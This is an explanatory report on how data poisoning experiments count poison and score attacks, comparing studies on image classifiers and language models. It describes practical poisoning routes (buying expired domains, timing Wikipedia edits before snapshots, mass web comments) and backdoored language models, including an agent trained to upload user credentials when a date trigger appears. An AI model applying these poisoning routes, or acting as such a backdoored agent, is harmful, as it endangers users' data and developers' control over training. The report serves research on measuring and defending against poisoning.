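# Measuring data poisoning: how to count the poison and how to score the attack

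## What a data poisoning experiment measures

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. The attacker adds harmful examples to the training set, and someone unaware of them trains a model that then misbehaves as the attacker planned. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the first known case to a 2006 attack on a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, face recognition systems and language models. Language models are an attractive target because their developers collect more text from the public web than anyone could read.

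Few real-world poisoning attacks are on record. NIST lists the Microsoft chatbot Tay, which Twitter users corrupted in under 24 hours in 2016, along with mass mailings meant to mislead Gmail's spam filter and doctored ransomware samples on the file-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning after their release, which made the attacks possible. Most of the evidence about poisoning comes from experiments in which researchers poison their own models and report how often the attack worked.

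Papers on data poisoning use terms inconsistently. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, reviewed 65 papers and found that some used "stealthy" to mean hard to detect and others used it to mean using little poisoned data. Some also used "poisoning" for attacks that tamper with the training procedure as well as the data. In this report, "poisoning" means attacks through the data alone. The *poison count*, k, is the number of poisoned examples in the training set. The *poisoning rate* is k divided by n, where n is the size of the whole training set, including the poisoned examples.

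### Three kinds of attack

An *availability attack* lowers the model's overall quality until its owner can no longer use it. In an early example that NIST describes, attackers wrote spam full of words that also occur in legitimate mail. A filter trained on these messages began to block legitimate mail too.

A *targeted triggerless attack* makes the model misclassify one chosen input, which the attacker leaves unmodified. The poisoned classifier might, for example, label one photograph of an airplane "frog" while still labeling other airplanes correctly. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning*, call the attack "triggerless" because the attacker acts only before training and adds nothing to the input when the model is in use.

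A *backdoor attack* makes the model misbehave only when a *trigger* is in its input. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) used a pair of reading glasses as the trigger. The face recognition system identified anyone wearing them as a person the attacker had chosen, but a different pair of glasses did not have this effect. With about 50 poisoned samples added to some 600,000 clean ones, backdoors triggered by a visual pattern succeeded more than 90% of the time, and the system still recognised everybody else as before.

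Some recent attacks fall between these definitions. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies poisoned language models that insert planted content whenever a user asks for a particular kind of task, such as writing a short verse. These attacks need no special trigger phrase, but they affect only that task, much as a backdoor affects only inputs that contain its trigger.

### One experiment from start to finish

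*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) describes an experiment small enough to follow all the way through. One of its two datasets is MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Khan and Abusaqer used 8,000 MNIST images for training and 2,000 for testing.

The target behaviour was for the classifier to read any digit as a zero if a small white square, the trigger, appeared in the corner of the image. To make the poisoned examples, the researchers stamped the square on randomly selected training images and relabelled them as zeros. They left the remaining images clean and trained the classifier on the mixture. At a poisoning rate of 5%, k = 400 of the n = 8,000 training images were poisoned. They also tried rates of 10% and 20%.

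They had first trained the same classifier on the untouched images. This *matched clean model* differs from the poisoned one only in that its training data contained no poison.

They then measured *clean accuracy*, the share of ordinary test images the poisoned model classified correctly, and the *attack success rate*, the share of stamped test images it classified as zeros. They excluded real zeros from the second measure because the model could classify a stamped zero correctly without the backdoor, and that would count as a successful attack.

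Khan and Abusaqer also ran an availability attack on the same data by giving randomly selected images wrong labels. The results for logistic regression, a simple classifier, show how the two attacks compare.

| Poisoning rate | Accuracy after wrong labels | Accuracy after backdoor | Backdoor success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean model) | 90.05% | 90.05% | – |
| 5% | 87.65% | 90.10% | 98.56% |
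| 10% | 85.90% | 89.80% | 98.89% |
| 20% | 83.00% | 89.80% | 98.84% |

The wrong labels lowered accuracy by up to seven points, which a routine check would catch. The backdoor lowered accuracy by at most a quarter of a point but worked on nearly every stamped image. A backdoor experiment therefore needs to measure both the drop in accuracy and how often the backdoor works on stamped images.

Success in the table is already close to its ceiling with 5% poison, so these runs cannot show how little poison would have been enough. The losses also do not carry over to other classifiers. A random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, fell only from 94.75% to 94.00% when a fifth of its labels were wrong.

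The last step is to repeat the whole process, because training depends on random choices, such as the order of the data. A number called the *seed* fixes those choices. Khan and Abusaqer used a single seed, so each poisoned entry in the table comes from one run. Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the process 100 times per experiment. In each *trial*, they drew a pretrained model and a target image at random, drew the images to be turned into poison, retrained the model and scored it.

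Measuring the success rate of a triggerless attack requires training many models, because each attack has a single target image and one model gives only a yes or a no. For a backdoor attack, one model is enough to produce a percentage, since the experimenter can stamp the trigger on as many test images as they like. Schwarzschild and colleagues report 92% success for a triggerless attack called feature collision, meaning that it worked in 92 out of 100 trials.

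### Terms from language model training

Experiments on language models follow the same steps but use some terms of their own. A language model reads and writes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts. *Pretraining* is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set, such as questions paired with good answers.

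*Post-training* is all the training after pretraining that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It includes fine-tuning on instructions and preference tuning, which brings the model's answers into line with what users expect and find acceptable (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*). An attacker can target any of these stages, and the amount of data differs hugely between them. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples plus 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones, whereas a pretraining set contains billions of tokens.

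In each small step of training, the model processes a group of examples, called a *batch*, and the training program then adjusts the model's parameters once to predict that group better. The *learning rate* sets the size of the adjustment. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned with batches of 32 examples and a learning rate of 0.00005.

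Training details are worth checking when reading a paper because they can determine whether an attack works. When Schwarzschild and colleagues poisoned image classifiers whose training included routine random flips and crops of the pictures, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 51%, and that of convex polytope, a rival attack, fell from 88% to 19%.

*Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens it is

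exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(token i | the tokens before it) ),

where P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every actual token a probability of 1 in 50 has a perplexity of 50. Fluent text scores low and random text scores high, which makes the measure handy for a backdoor whose effect is gibberish. Souly and colleagues let their models continue the same passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the two continuations. One caution comes from van Duijn and colleagues: the figure depends on how a model cuts text into tokens, so perplexities from models with different token vocabularies are not directly comparable.

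The *Chinchilla rule* is to pretrain on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 13 billion parameters gets about 260 billion tokens. The rule goes back to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), for which researchers trained over 400 models to find the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. They concluded that training tokens should double whenever model size doubles, and they built a model called Chinchilla on that principle.

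The rule matters for poisoning because it ties the amount of clean data to the size of the model. If an attacker has to poison a fixed share of the data, a larger model requires more poison. Souly and colleagues found instead that a fixed number of documents, about 250, was enough to plant a simple backdoor at every model size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

Developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, however. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) gives figures for 257 published models. Among those of the standard "dense" design, the median is about 1,040 tokens per parameter for models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, and 210 for models with 10 to 100 billion. At 210, a 13-billion-parameter model would be trained on about 2.7 trillion tokens, roughly ten times as many as under the 20-token rule. An experiment that follows the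 rule therefore mixes its poison with much less clean text than is used to train a typical released model of that size.

### Why "90% success at 1% poison" is not enough

Suppose two teams each measure a backdoor in an image classifier honestly and report 90% success at a poisoning rate of 1%.

| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 5,000 images, 50 of them poisoned | 1,000,000 images, 10,000 of them poisoned |
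| Success rule | A stamped image gets the attacker's label | A stamped image gets any wrong label |
| Targets | Classes drawn at random | One pair of classes, picked by the authors |
| Runs | 20 trained models | One trained model |
| Matched clean model, same test | 2% | 30% |

Both studies poisoned 1% of the training set, but because the sets differed in size, the attacker in Study A had to place 50 images and the attacker in Study B 10,000. The two attacks are equally demanding if success depends on the share of poison, but Study B's is 200 times as demanding if success depends on the number of poisoned images. We can't tell which is true from the 1% figure alone. When Schwarzschild and colleagues held the rate at 1% and varied the size of the dataset, success followed no consistent trend across attacks. The curves for feature collision and convex polytope crossed, so a reader who knows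 only the percentage can't tell which of the two attacks is stronger.

The success rules differ as well. Fendley and colleagues write the rule as a function that returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The targeted version returns 1 only if the model's answer is the attacker's label, and the untargeted version returns 1 if the answer is anything but the true label. With ten classes, one answer satisfies Study A's rule and nine satisfy Study B's, so an attack that merely broke the classifier would score very well in Study B.

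Study B also used a hand-picked pair of classes, perhaps unintentionally an easy one. Schwarzschild and colleagues noticed that the original feature collision experiments largely used frogs and airplanes, and the convex polytope experiments used only ships and frogs. When they drew pairs at random, the success rates changed dramatically. And because Study B trained only one model, its 90% could be typical or lucky, and another seed could have given 60%.

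In Study A, a clean model, trained without poison, gives the attacker's label to 2% of stamped images, so the attack accounts for nearly all of the 90%. In Study B, the clean model gets 30% of stamped images wrong, perhaps because the stamp hides part of the object. Up to a third of the reported successes would therefore have happened without the attack. Neither study has yet shown that its poisoned model still classifies unstamped images correctly, so a reader cannot tell whether the attack planted a backdoor or damaged the model generally.

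The discussion below covers these five unknowns in order. The size of the training set comes first and takes the most room because it raises the question of whether an attacker's budget is a fraction of that set or an absolute number of documents. That part covers the 250-document experiments. The success rule, the choice of targets and triggers, the number of runs and the comparison with a clean model follow.

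## Units for the amount of poison

The two invented studies above both poisoned 1% of their data, which was 50 images in one and 10,000 in the other. An experiment's *budget* is its limit on the attacker, and papers state budgets in at least six units.

| Unit | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Poison count | k | How many examples must the attacker get into the training set? |
| Poisoning rate | k/n | What share of the training examples is poisoned? |
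| Token rate | kL/T | What share of the training text is poisoned? |
| Class share | poisoned examples in a class ÷ all examples in that class | How much of the data about one category comes from the attacker? |
| Exposures | k × epochs | How many times does the model train on a poisoned example? |
| Cost or access | dollars, web pages, edits | What must the attacker buy or control? |

Here L is the average length of a poisoned document in tokens, T is the number of tokens in the whole training set, and an *epoch* is one full pass through that set.

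### Converting one unit into another

In the 250-document experiments, the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000. That was 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens Souly and colleagues used to train their 600-million-parameter model, and 0.00016% of the 260 billion they used for their 13-billion-parameter model. The token rate fell by a factor of more than 20, although the attacker's work was the same.

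Neither percentage is the poisoning rate. Since T is n times the average length of all documents,

token rate = poisoning rate × (L ÷ average document length).

The two rates agree only when the poisoned documents are of average length. If the documents in the 260-billion-token set averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be 260 million of them, and the poisoning rate would be about 0.0001%.

Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Souly and colleagues built each poisoned document from up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, the trigger, and 400 to 900 random tokens from one tokenizer's vocabulary. Few documents should exceed 1,200 tokens by that tokenizer's count. The documents' average of 1,680 tokens is probably higher because the models' own tokenizer split the random text into more pieces.

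Converting a percentage of tokens into a number of documents requires the size of the training set and the length of each poisoned document. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) set most of their poisoning budgets at 0.1% of tokens. In a training set of one trillion tokens, that would be one billion poisoned tokens, or nearly 600,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. They pretrained on 100 billion tokens and also tried much smaller budgets. A backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish clearly survived post-training when 0.001% of the tokens, or one million, were poisoned.

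The 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents would have been 0.00042% of Zhang and colleagues' training set, a little under half of the million tokens they used. The document counts probably differ more than the token counts. Zhang and colleagues used short simulated chats containing the trigger and 256 bytes of random characters, so their million tokens probably amounted to several thousand documents.

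The count also depends on whether copies are included. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studied short question-and-answer pairs that an attacker could post as comments under web pages. The pairs averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. The largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about 52 billion tokens, so the lowest poison rate, 0.001% of tokens, meant 520,000 tokens of poison. That is only slightly more text than in the 250-document experiments, but it amounts to some 10,000 pairs. Each experiment used just 40 different pairs, so each pair must have appeared about 260 times. The poison count k includes copies and is therefore about 10,000 here, whereas a count of distinct texts would be 40.

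Repeated passes through the data have a similar effect. Schwarzschild and colleagues offer two tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One fine-tunes a model for 40 epochs on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. The other trains a model from scratch for 200 epochs on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned. The poisoning rate is 1% in both, but the first model gets 25 × 40 = 1,000 exposures to poisoned images and the second gets 500 × 200 = 100,000. The training program also flips and crops the images at random, so a model rarely trains on exactly the same picture twice.

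Pretraining a language model often takes a single pass over the data, in which case exposures equal k. The exception is text that developers repeat or weight more heavily because they consider it good. Zhang and colleagues note that developers often do this with Wikipedia, so one poisoned article could count as several exposures.

Class share, the fraction of a class that is poisoned, matters when all the poison is in one class, as in the attacks that Schwarzschild and colleagues tested. Their 25 poisoned images are 1% of the smaller training set but 10% of the 250 images in their class. If classes are equal in size, the class share is the poisoning rate times the number of classes. In ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, poisoning 10% of one class would therefore affect only 0.01% of the data.

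### Where fractions and counts came from

The fraction came from robust statistics, the study of estimates that hold up when some of the data are bad. *How Hard Is Robust Mean Estimation?* (2019) traces the standard model to work by the statistician Peter Huber in the 1960s. In Huber's *contamination model*, each observation comes from the mixture

(1 − ε) × P + ε × Q,

where P is the distribution the statistician wants to learn about, Q is an arbitrary source of bad data, and ε is the probability that an observation comes from Q.

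Under this model, the number of bad observations is random. With ε = 1%, a dataset of 10,000 observations would typically contain about 100 bad ones, give or take 10. The *Lecture Notes* (2019) on robust statistical learning theory describe a closely related model in which the share of outliers is fixed, as it is with the poisoning rate k/n.

The fraction of data poisoned is the natural unit for something like an average. If 1% of measurements are 100 units too high, the average comes out 1 unit too high, whether there are a thousand measurements or a million. If the number of measurements that are 100 units too high stays fixed at ten, the error falls from 1 unit to 0.001 units as the sample grows from a thousand to a million.

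Researchers who proved guarantees against poisoning also used the fraction. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) derived approximate upper limits on the damage that a broad family of attacks could do when the defender discards outliers and trains on the remaining data. On IMDB film reviews, they found that adding 3% poisoned data could raise the classifier's error from 12% to 23%.

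Adding 3% poison to a clean dataset gives a poisoning rate slightly below 3%, because the rate is a share of the final training set. Three poisoned reviews for every 100 clean ones make up 3/103, or 2.9%, of that set. The difference is negligible here but grows with the amount of poison. Adding 50%, for example, gives a poisoning rate of one third. By 2021 the percentage was the field's standard budget measure, according to Schwarzschild and colleagues, who criticised it.

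Huber's model gives every observation the same chance of being corrupted, which poorly describes training data from many sources. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) generalises the model to let each data point have its own corruption rate. A developer could then assign one rate to Wikipedia and another to anonymous web comments. The expected overall rate is the average of the source rates, weighted by how much data each source supplies.

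Counts were already common in another line of work on provable defences. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) defines the *attack size* as the number of examples an attacker inserts or removes. It also describes Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence that splits the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote.

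Suppose 100 models, each trained on a separate part of the training set, vote on a photograph, 70 for "airplane" and 30 for "frog". Each training example belongs to only one part, so inserting or removing it can change at most one vote. If 19 votes switch from "airplane" to "frog", "airplane" still wins by 51 to 49. The defence therefore guarantees this prediction against any attack that inserts or removes up to 19 examples, however many the training set contains.

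Attack size can differ from the poison count because altering an existing example counts as one removal and one insertion. When 400 images of digits were stamped and relabelled, the poison count k was 400 but the attack size was 800.

### What it costs to place poison

Neither the count nor the fraction of poisoned examples measures an attacker's expenses. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, so anyone who wants the pictures has to download them from the original sites. Some of those sites' domain names have since expired, and an attacker can buy one and serve new pictures from the old addresses.

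In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated the price of this attack without carrying it out. For $60 a year, they estimated, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of 408 million captioned images. That is about 40,000 images at roughly 0.15 cents each. For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.05%, or 204,000 images, at about half a cent each. The price per image rises because a sensible attacker first buys the domains with the lowest price per image.

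An attacker's $1,000 buys much more poison in some datasets than in others. The shares below are the minimums that Carlini and colleagues report, and the last column multiplies each share by the dataset's size.

| Dataset | Images | Share for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 0.61% | 610 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 0.12% | 14,400 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.05% | 204,000 |
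| COYO-700M | 747 million | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.01% | 232,000 |

The same money buys a larger share of FaceScrub than of the other datasets, but far fewer images. Age explains part of the difference in share, since FaceScrub dates from 2014 and the others from 2021 or later, so more of its domains have had time to expire.

These prices are also for arbitrary images, while a real attack may need particular ones. Someone who buys an expired domain can change an image but not its caption, so Carlini and colleagues looked for captions that suited their targets on domains costing $1,000 in total. In a simulation on their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model for 32 epochs, for a total of 32,000 exposures to poisoned images. The attack made the model misclassify the chosen image in 60% of cases.

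The $60 estimate uses domain prices from 2023. LAION-400M's maintainers have since published a digital fingerprint of each image, so a downloader who checks the fingerprints can reject replaced images.

Wikipedia edits are free, but volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. Training sets draw on official snapshots, which Wikipedia makes on the 1st and 20th of each month by copying articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article just before it is copied. Carlini and colleagues used records of past edits and reversals to estimate that well-timed edits could reach the snapshot in 6.5% of English articles. They expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker below that figure, though repeated attempts on the same article would help the attacker. The estimates for the other languages they examined ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

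Zhang and colleagues used this 6.5% estimate to argue that a budget of 0.1% was realistic. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the pretraining data for OLMo, an openly documented language model, and 6.5% of 4.3% is about 0.28% (they give 0.27%). But Carlini and colleagues estimated a share of documents, and Zhang and colleagues treated it as a share of tokens. The two shares would be equal if the attacker replaced whole articles of average length. Inserting one sentence into each article would poison just as many documents but far fewer tokens.

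The result also depends on the training set. Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer collection. At that share, the same edits would affect about 0.004% of its documents.

Comments on other people's web pages offer a wider route, but most would never reach a model. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment aimed at a random page ends up in the training data as a product of three probabilities:

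- The page has a comment section: 3.4%.
- The comment survives when software extracts the page's text: 71.9%.
- The page then passes the filters for language and quality: 5.5%.

The product of these is 0.13%. An attacker would need to try about 250 ÷ 0.0013, or 190,000, pages to land 250 poisoned documents. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million to allow for a lower chance of success, and consider this feasible with automated posting. Only about 6,500 of the 190,000 pages would have a comment section, so an attacker who could identify those pages in advance would save most of the effort.

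The estimate is based on simulated comments and uses the figure of 250 from experiments with much longer poisoned documents. If short comments work less well, the attacker would need more of them. Graf and colleagues also examined automated web advertising and found that the ads' text does not appear in the extracted pages, so an attacker could spend any amount on such ads and still have a poison count of zero.

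For image datasets built from search results, an attacker's access depends on how many results come from one source. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and checked the first 100 results. The number from the leading source ranged from 5 for "frog" to 14 for "dog". An attacker who controlled the leading source would therefore control 5% to 14% of one class. In a balanced dataset, that is 0.5% to 1.4% of the data with ten classes, or 0.005% to 0.014% with 1,000 classes.

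### When a count fits and when a fraction fits

Experiments can test whether the count or the fraction better predicts success, but each describes a different kind of attacker. A count suits an attacker who writes documents and places them one by one. This attacker's work does not grow when the developer collects more clean text, and the attacker may not know how large the training set is.

For such an attacker, a fixed percentage is a misleading measure of effort. At 1,680 tokens per document, poisoning 0.1% of the training tokens takes about 7,000 documents for Souly and colleagues' 600-million-parameter model and 155,000 for their 13-billion-parameter model.

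A fraction shows how much clean data surrounds each poisoned example. It also suits an attacker who controls a fixed share of the sources. Suppose one in 100 contractors who write fine-tuning examples is malicious. If the developer orders ten times as many examples from the same group, ten times as many will be poisoned, and the poisoning rate will stay at about 1%.

The expected fraction of poisoned documents also stays the same when a developer trains on a random sample of a larger collection. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, used about 5% of the full OLMo data. If a collection held 250 poisoned documents, a random 5% of it would contain 12 or 13 on average. An attacker who needs 250 documents in such a sample would have to plant about 5,000 in the full collection.

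## How to test whether count or fraction governs success

Experiments that test whether the poison count k or the poisoning rate ε predicts success are tricky to design because ε = k/n, where n is the size of the dataset. Choosing any two of these values fixes the third.

The usual experiment is a *sweep*, which holds one quantity fixed and changes another in steps. The third then changes as well.

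| Held fixed | What changes | Prediction if only the count matters | Prediction if only the fraction matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset size n | k and ε rise together | Success rises | Success rises |
| Poison count k | n rises, ε falls | No change | Success falls |
| Poisoning rate ε | n and k rise together | Success rises | No change |

Khan and Abusaqer held the dataset at 8,000 digits and raised the rate from 5% to 20%. The count and fraction rules predict the same result for that design, so it can't distinguish them. A sweep with a fixed count or a fixed rate can rule out one rule, but it can't measure the separate effects of poison and clean data. If success rises at a fixed rate, the extra poison may have had a large effect that the extra clean data partly cancelled, or a smaller effect that the clean data did not reduce.

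### A grid and a regression

The remedy is to vary k and n independently, train models at each combination, and fit an equation to the results:

logit(ASR) = a + b log k + c log n + d log M.

ASR is the attack success rate and M is the number of model parameters. The *logit* of a success rate p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds of success. It is 0 at 50%, 1.39 at 80% and −1.39 at 20%. A straight line fitted to the success rate itself would soon predict values above 100% or below zero. If the other logarithms are to base 10, b is the change in the logit when only the poison count grows tenfold, and c is the change when only the dataset grows tenfold.

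If only the count matters, c = 0. If only the fraction matters, c = −b, because b log k − b log n = b log(k/n) = b log ε. Many attacks could fall between the two. For a model of a given size, success stays constant when b log k + c log n does, so the count needed grows as n^(−c/b). An exponent of 0 means a fixed count is enough, and an exponent of 1 means the attacker needs a fixed fraction.

The invented grid below shows success rates for one model size, with the poisoning rate in brackets.

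| | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 100 | 20% (1%) | 5.9% (0.1%) | 1.5% (0.01%) |
| k = 1,000 | 80% (10%) | 50% (1%) | 20% (0.1%) |
| k = 10,000 | – | 94.1% (10%) | 80% (1%) |

With 1,000 poisoned examples, making the dataset ten times larger lowers success from 80% to 50% and the logit from 1.39 to 0, so c = −1.39. In a dataset of 100,000, using ten times as many poisoned examples raises success from 5.9% to 50% and the logit from −2.77 to 0, so b = 2.77. The power −c/b is therefore one half, which means the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the square root of the dataset's size. This matches the grid, where 100 poisoned examples in 10,000 work as well as 1,000 in a million.

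Two teams could measure the same attack correctly and reach opposite conclusions. If one team tested only k = 1,000, it would see success fall from 80% to 20% as the dataset grew and conclude that large datasets protect a model. If the other held the rate at 1%, it would see success rise from 20% to 80% and conclude the opposite. The second team could estimate only the sum b + c = 1.39, so a pure count rule with b = 1.39 and c = 0 would fit its data just as well.

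The most useful runs are at combinations where the attack sometimes works and sometimes fails. If it succeeds every time throughout the grid, c will look like zero even if it isn't, because the success rate is already at its maximum. Fitting the equation to individual successes and failures is also better than fitting it to percentages, since the logit of 100% is infinite.

The equation is only one form the relationship could take. Souly and colleagues used a program to search for formulas that fit their results, and in fine-tuning the necessary count grew roughly as log log n, which is slower than any positive power of n.

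### Holding the rate at 1%

Schwarzschild and colleagues ran the best-known fixed-rate sweep in 2021. They kept the poisoning rate at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 CIFAR-10 images (5 poisons) to all 50,000 (500 poisons).

They tested four attacks. Feature collision alters each poison image slightly so that the network's internal representation of it is close to the target's. Convex polytope surrounds the target's representation with those of several poisons. The clean-label backdoor distorts correctly labelled images and stamps a small patch on them. The hidden-trigger backdoor leaves the patch out of the training images but gives them internal representations like those of patched images.

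| Attack | 5 in 500 | 25 in 2,500 | 100 in 10,000 | 300 in 30,000 | 500 in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 46% | 67% | 72% | 72% | 78% |
| Convex polytope | 100% | 98% | 82% | 55% | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 6% | 2% | 4% | 30% | 92% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26% | 43% | 55% | 59% | 53% |

If the fraction alone determined success, success would be the same across each row. The standard errors are at most about 7 percentage points, far too small to explain the differences within rows.

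A pure count rule fails as well. Under that rule, no attack should have weakened, because the number of poisons grew 100-fold over the sweep, but convex polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%. For that attack b + c is negative, so the larger dataset hurt it more than the additional poison helped.

The regression's straight line in log k also fits the clean-label backdoor poorly. The attack's success stayed at or below 10% up to 200 poisons, then climbed to 30% at 300, 68% at 400 and 92% at 500. Dataset size may also have had a second effect here, because this was the only attack whose victim was trained from scratch. In separate tests, ResNet-18, a standard network, classified about 60% of test images correctly after training on 2,500 images and about 95% after training on all 50,000. A larger n therefore improves the classifier as well as diluting the poison.

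The rows are not directly comparable, because Schwarzschild and colleagues gave each attack a training set-up modelled on its original paper. They fine-tuned a whole network for feature collision, retrained only the last layer for convex polytope and the hidden-trigger backdoor, and trained a new network for the clean-label backdoor. These differences could explain why one attack's success rose while another's fell. They do not make either rule fit the results, because each attack's set-up was meant to stay the same as the dataset grew.

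Schwarzschild and colleagues then repeated the sweep in a single setting, with a network pretrained on other images and a new final layer trained on the poisoned data. Success rates showed no steady trend. Feature collision scored 2%, 14%, 22%, 10%, 23%, 14% and 18% as the number of poisons rose from 5 to 500. Convex polytope rose from 19% to 33% at 25 poisons and ended at 4%. The two backdoors never exceeded 10%, so their results are of little use for testing either rule.

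In the same setting, they also varied the number of poisons while keeping the dataset at 2,500 images. Together, the two experiments give a small grid of measured results.

| Attack | 25 in 2,500 (1%) | 100 in 2,500 (4%) | 100 in 10,000 (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 59% | 23% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 38% | 19% |

Feature collision behaved almost exactly as a fraction rule predicts. Four times as much poison raised success from 22% to 59%, and four times as much data brought it back to 23%, giving slopes of b = 2.7 and c = −2.6. For convex polytope, the extra poison made little difference and the extra data halved the success rate, giving b = 0.4 and c = −1.6. These slopes are rough, because each percentage has a standard error of 4 or 5 points and no cells are left to check the fit.

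The gap is larger with 250 poisons, where feature collision succeeded 93% of the time in a set of 2,500 images and 14% of the time in a set of 25,000. But each class in the smaller set had only 250 images, so the poison replaced every clean example of its class. The 93% result therefore reflects the removal of clean data as much as the addition of poison.

### Two language model experiments that disagree

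Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a much fuller grid in *SilentCall*. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model to work as an agent, a system that carries out tasks by issuing computer commands. When the date in its instructions fell in 2026, the poisoned agent added a command that uploaded the user's credentials. They varied the number of poisoned conversations from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181, across 161 training runs. They counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of requests with the trigger.

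No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, regardless of the amount of clean data. Runs commonly succeeded at about 1,000. With the smallest clean set, 750 poisoned examples failed even though they made up 49% of the data. With the largest clean set, 1,000 would make up only 24%. Pallakonda and colleagues found no steady trend when they grouped the runs by poisoning rate instead of count.

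Their grid varies the number of clean examples rather than n, which is better when poison makes up a large share of the data. If n stays fixed, each added poisoned example replaces a clean one, so the experiment changes two things at once. The regression works the same way with the clean count in place of n, because the ratio of poisoned to clean examples determines the poisoning rate.

The grid is strong evidence against a pure fraction rule, under which four times as much clean data would require four times as much poison. It is weaker evidence that clean data has no effect. If the necessary count grew with the fourth root of the clean data, for example, it would rise by only 41% across the grid. That increase would be hard to see near the threshold, where four runs that differed only in their seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

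The ratio of poisoned to clean data did matter for how often backdoors fired without the trigger. Among installed backdoors whose poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of 36 fired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 fired that rarely. Fitting the regression to unwanted firing would therefore lead to a different conclusion than fitting it to attack success.

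Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found that the fraction determined attack success. They instructed one language model to love a chosen subject, such as Catholicism, and had it write short answers to ordinary questions. They removed every answer that visibly referred to the subject and fine-tuned another model on the rest. The second model still picked up the preference. They measured success by how often it named Catholicism in answer to 50 versions of a question about its favourite.

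Draganov and colleagues found that a training set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was as effective as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean examples. The poisoned fraction was 40% in both, so equal success means b + c = 0, as the fraction rule predicts. They contrast this result with Souly and colleagues' finding that the count determines success. But they only doubled the data, which may be too small a change to reveal a modest effect of the count.

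Both experiments involved fine-tuning language models on a few thousand examples, so neither the stage of training nor the scale of the data explains the disagreement. The attacks differ more, since Pallakonda and colleagues taught a model one fixed command that depended on a trigger, while Draganov and colleagues shifted a general preference without a trigger. A result for one kind of behaviour may not hold for another.

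### When model size changes too

The regression's last term, d log M, is included because larger models may learn a backdoor from fewer examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) gives an example from fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. A model with 1.5 billion parameters needed 23 poisoned examples for the attack to succeed reliably (more than 90% of the time, with little variation between seeds), while a model with 7 billion needed 15 or fewer.

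With success and dataset size held constant, the necessary count scales as M^(−d/b). A drop from 23 to 15 over a 4.7-fold increase in parameters gives a d/b of about 0.28, and a threshold below 15 would make d/b larger. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the necessary count was lower for the larger model.

Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with ten times the parameters trains on ten times the tokens. If the average document length stays the same, log n and log M rise by the same amount, so the regression can estimate only the sum c + d. If an experimenter plants the same number of poisoned documents in every training set and success stays flat, clean data and model size may both be irrelevant, or dilution may weaken the attack while the larger model's faster learning offsets it.

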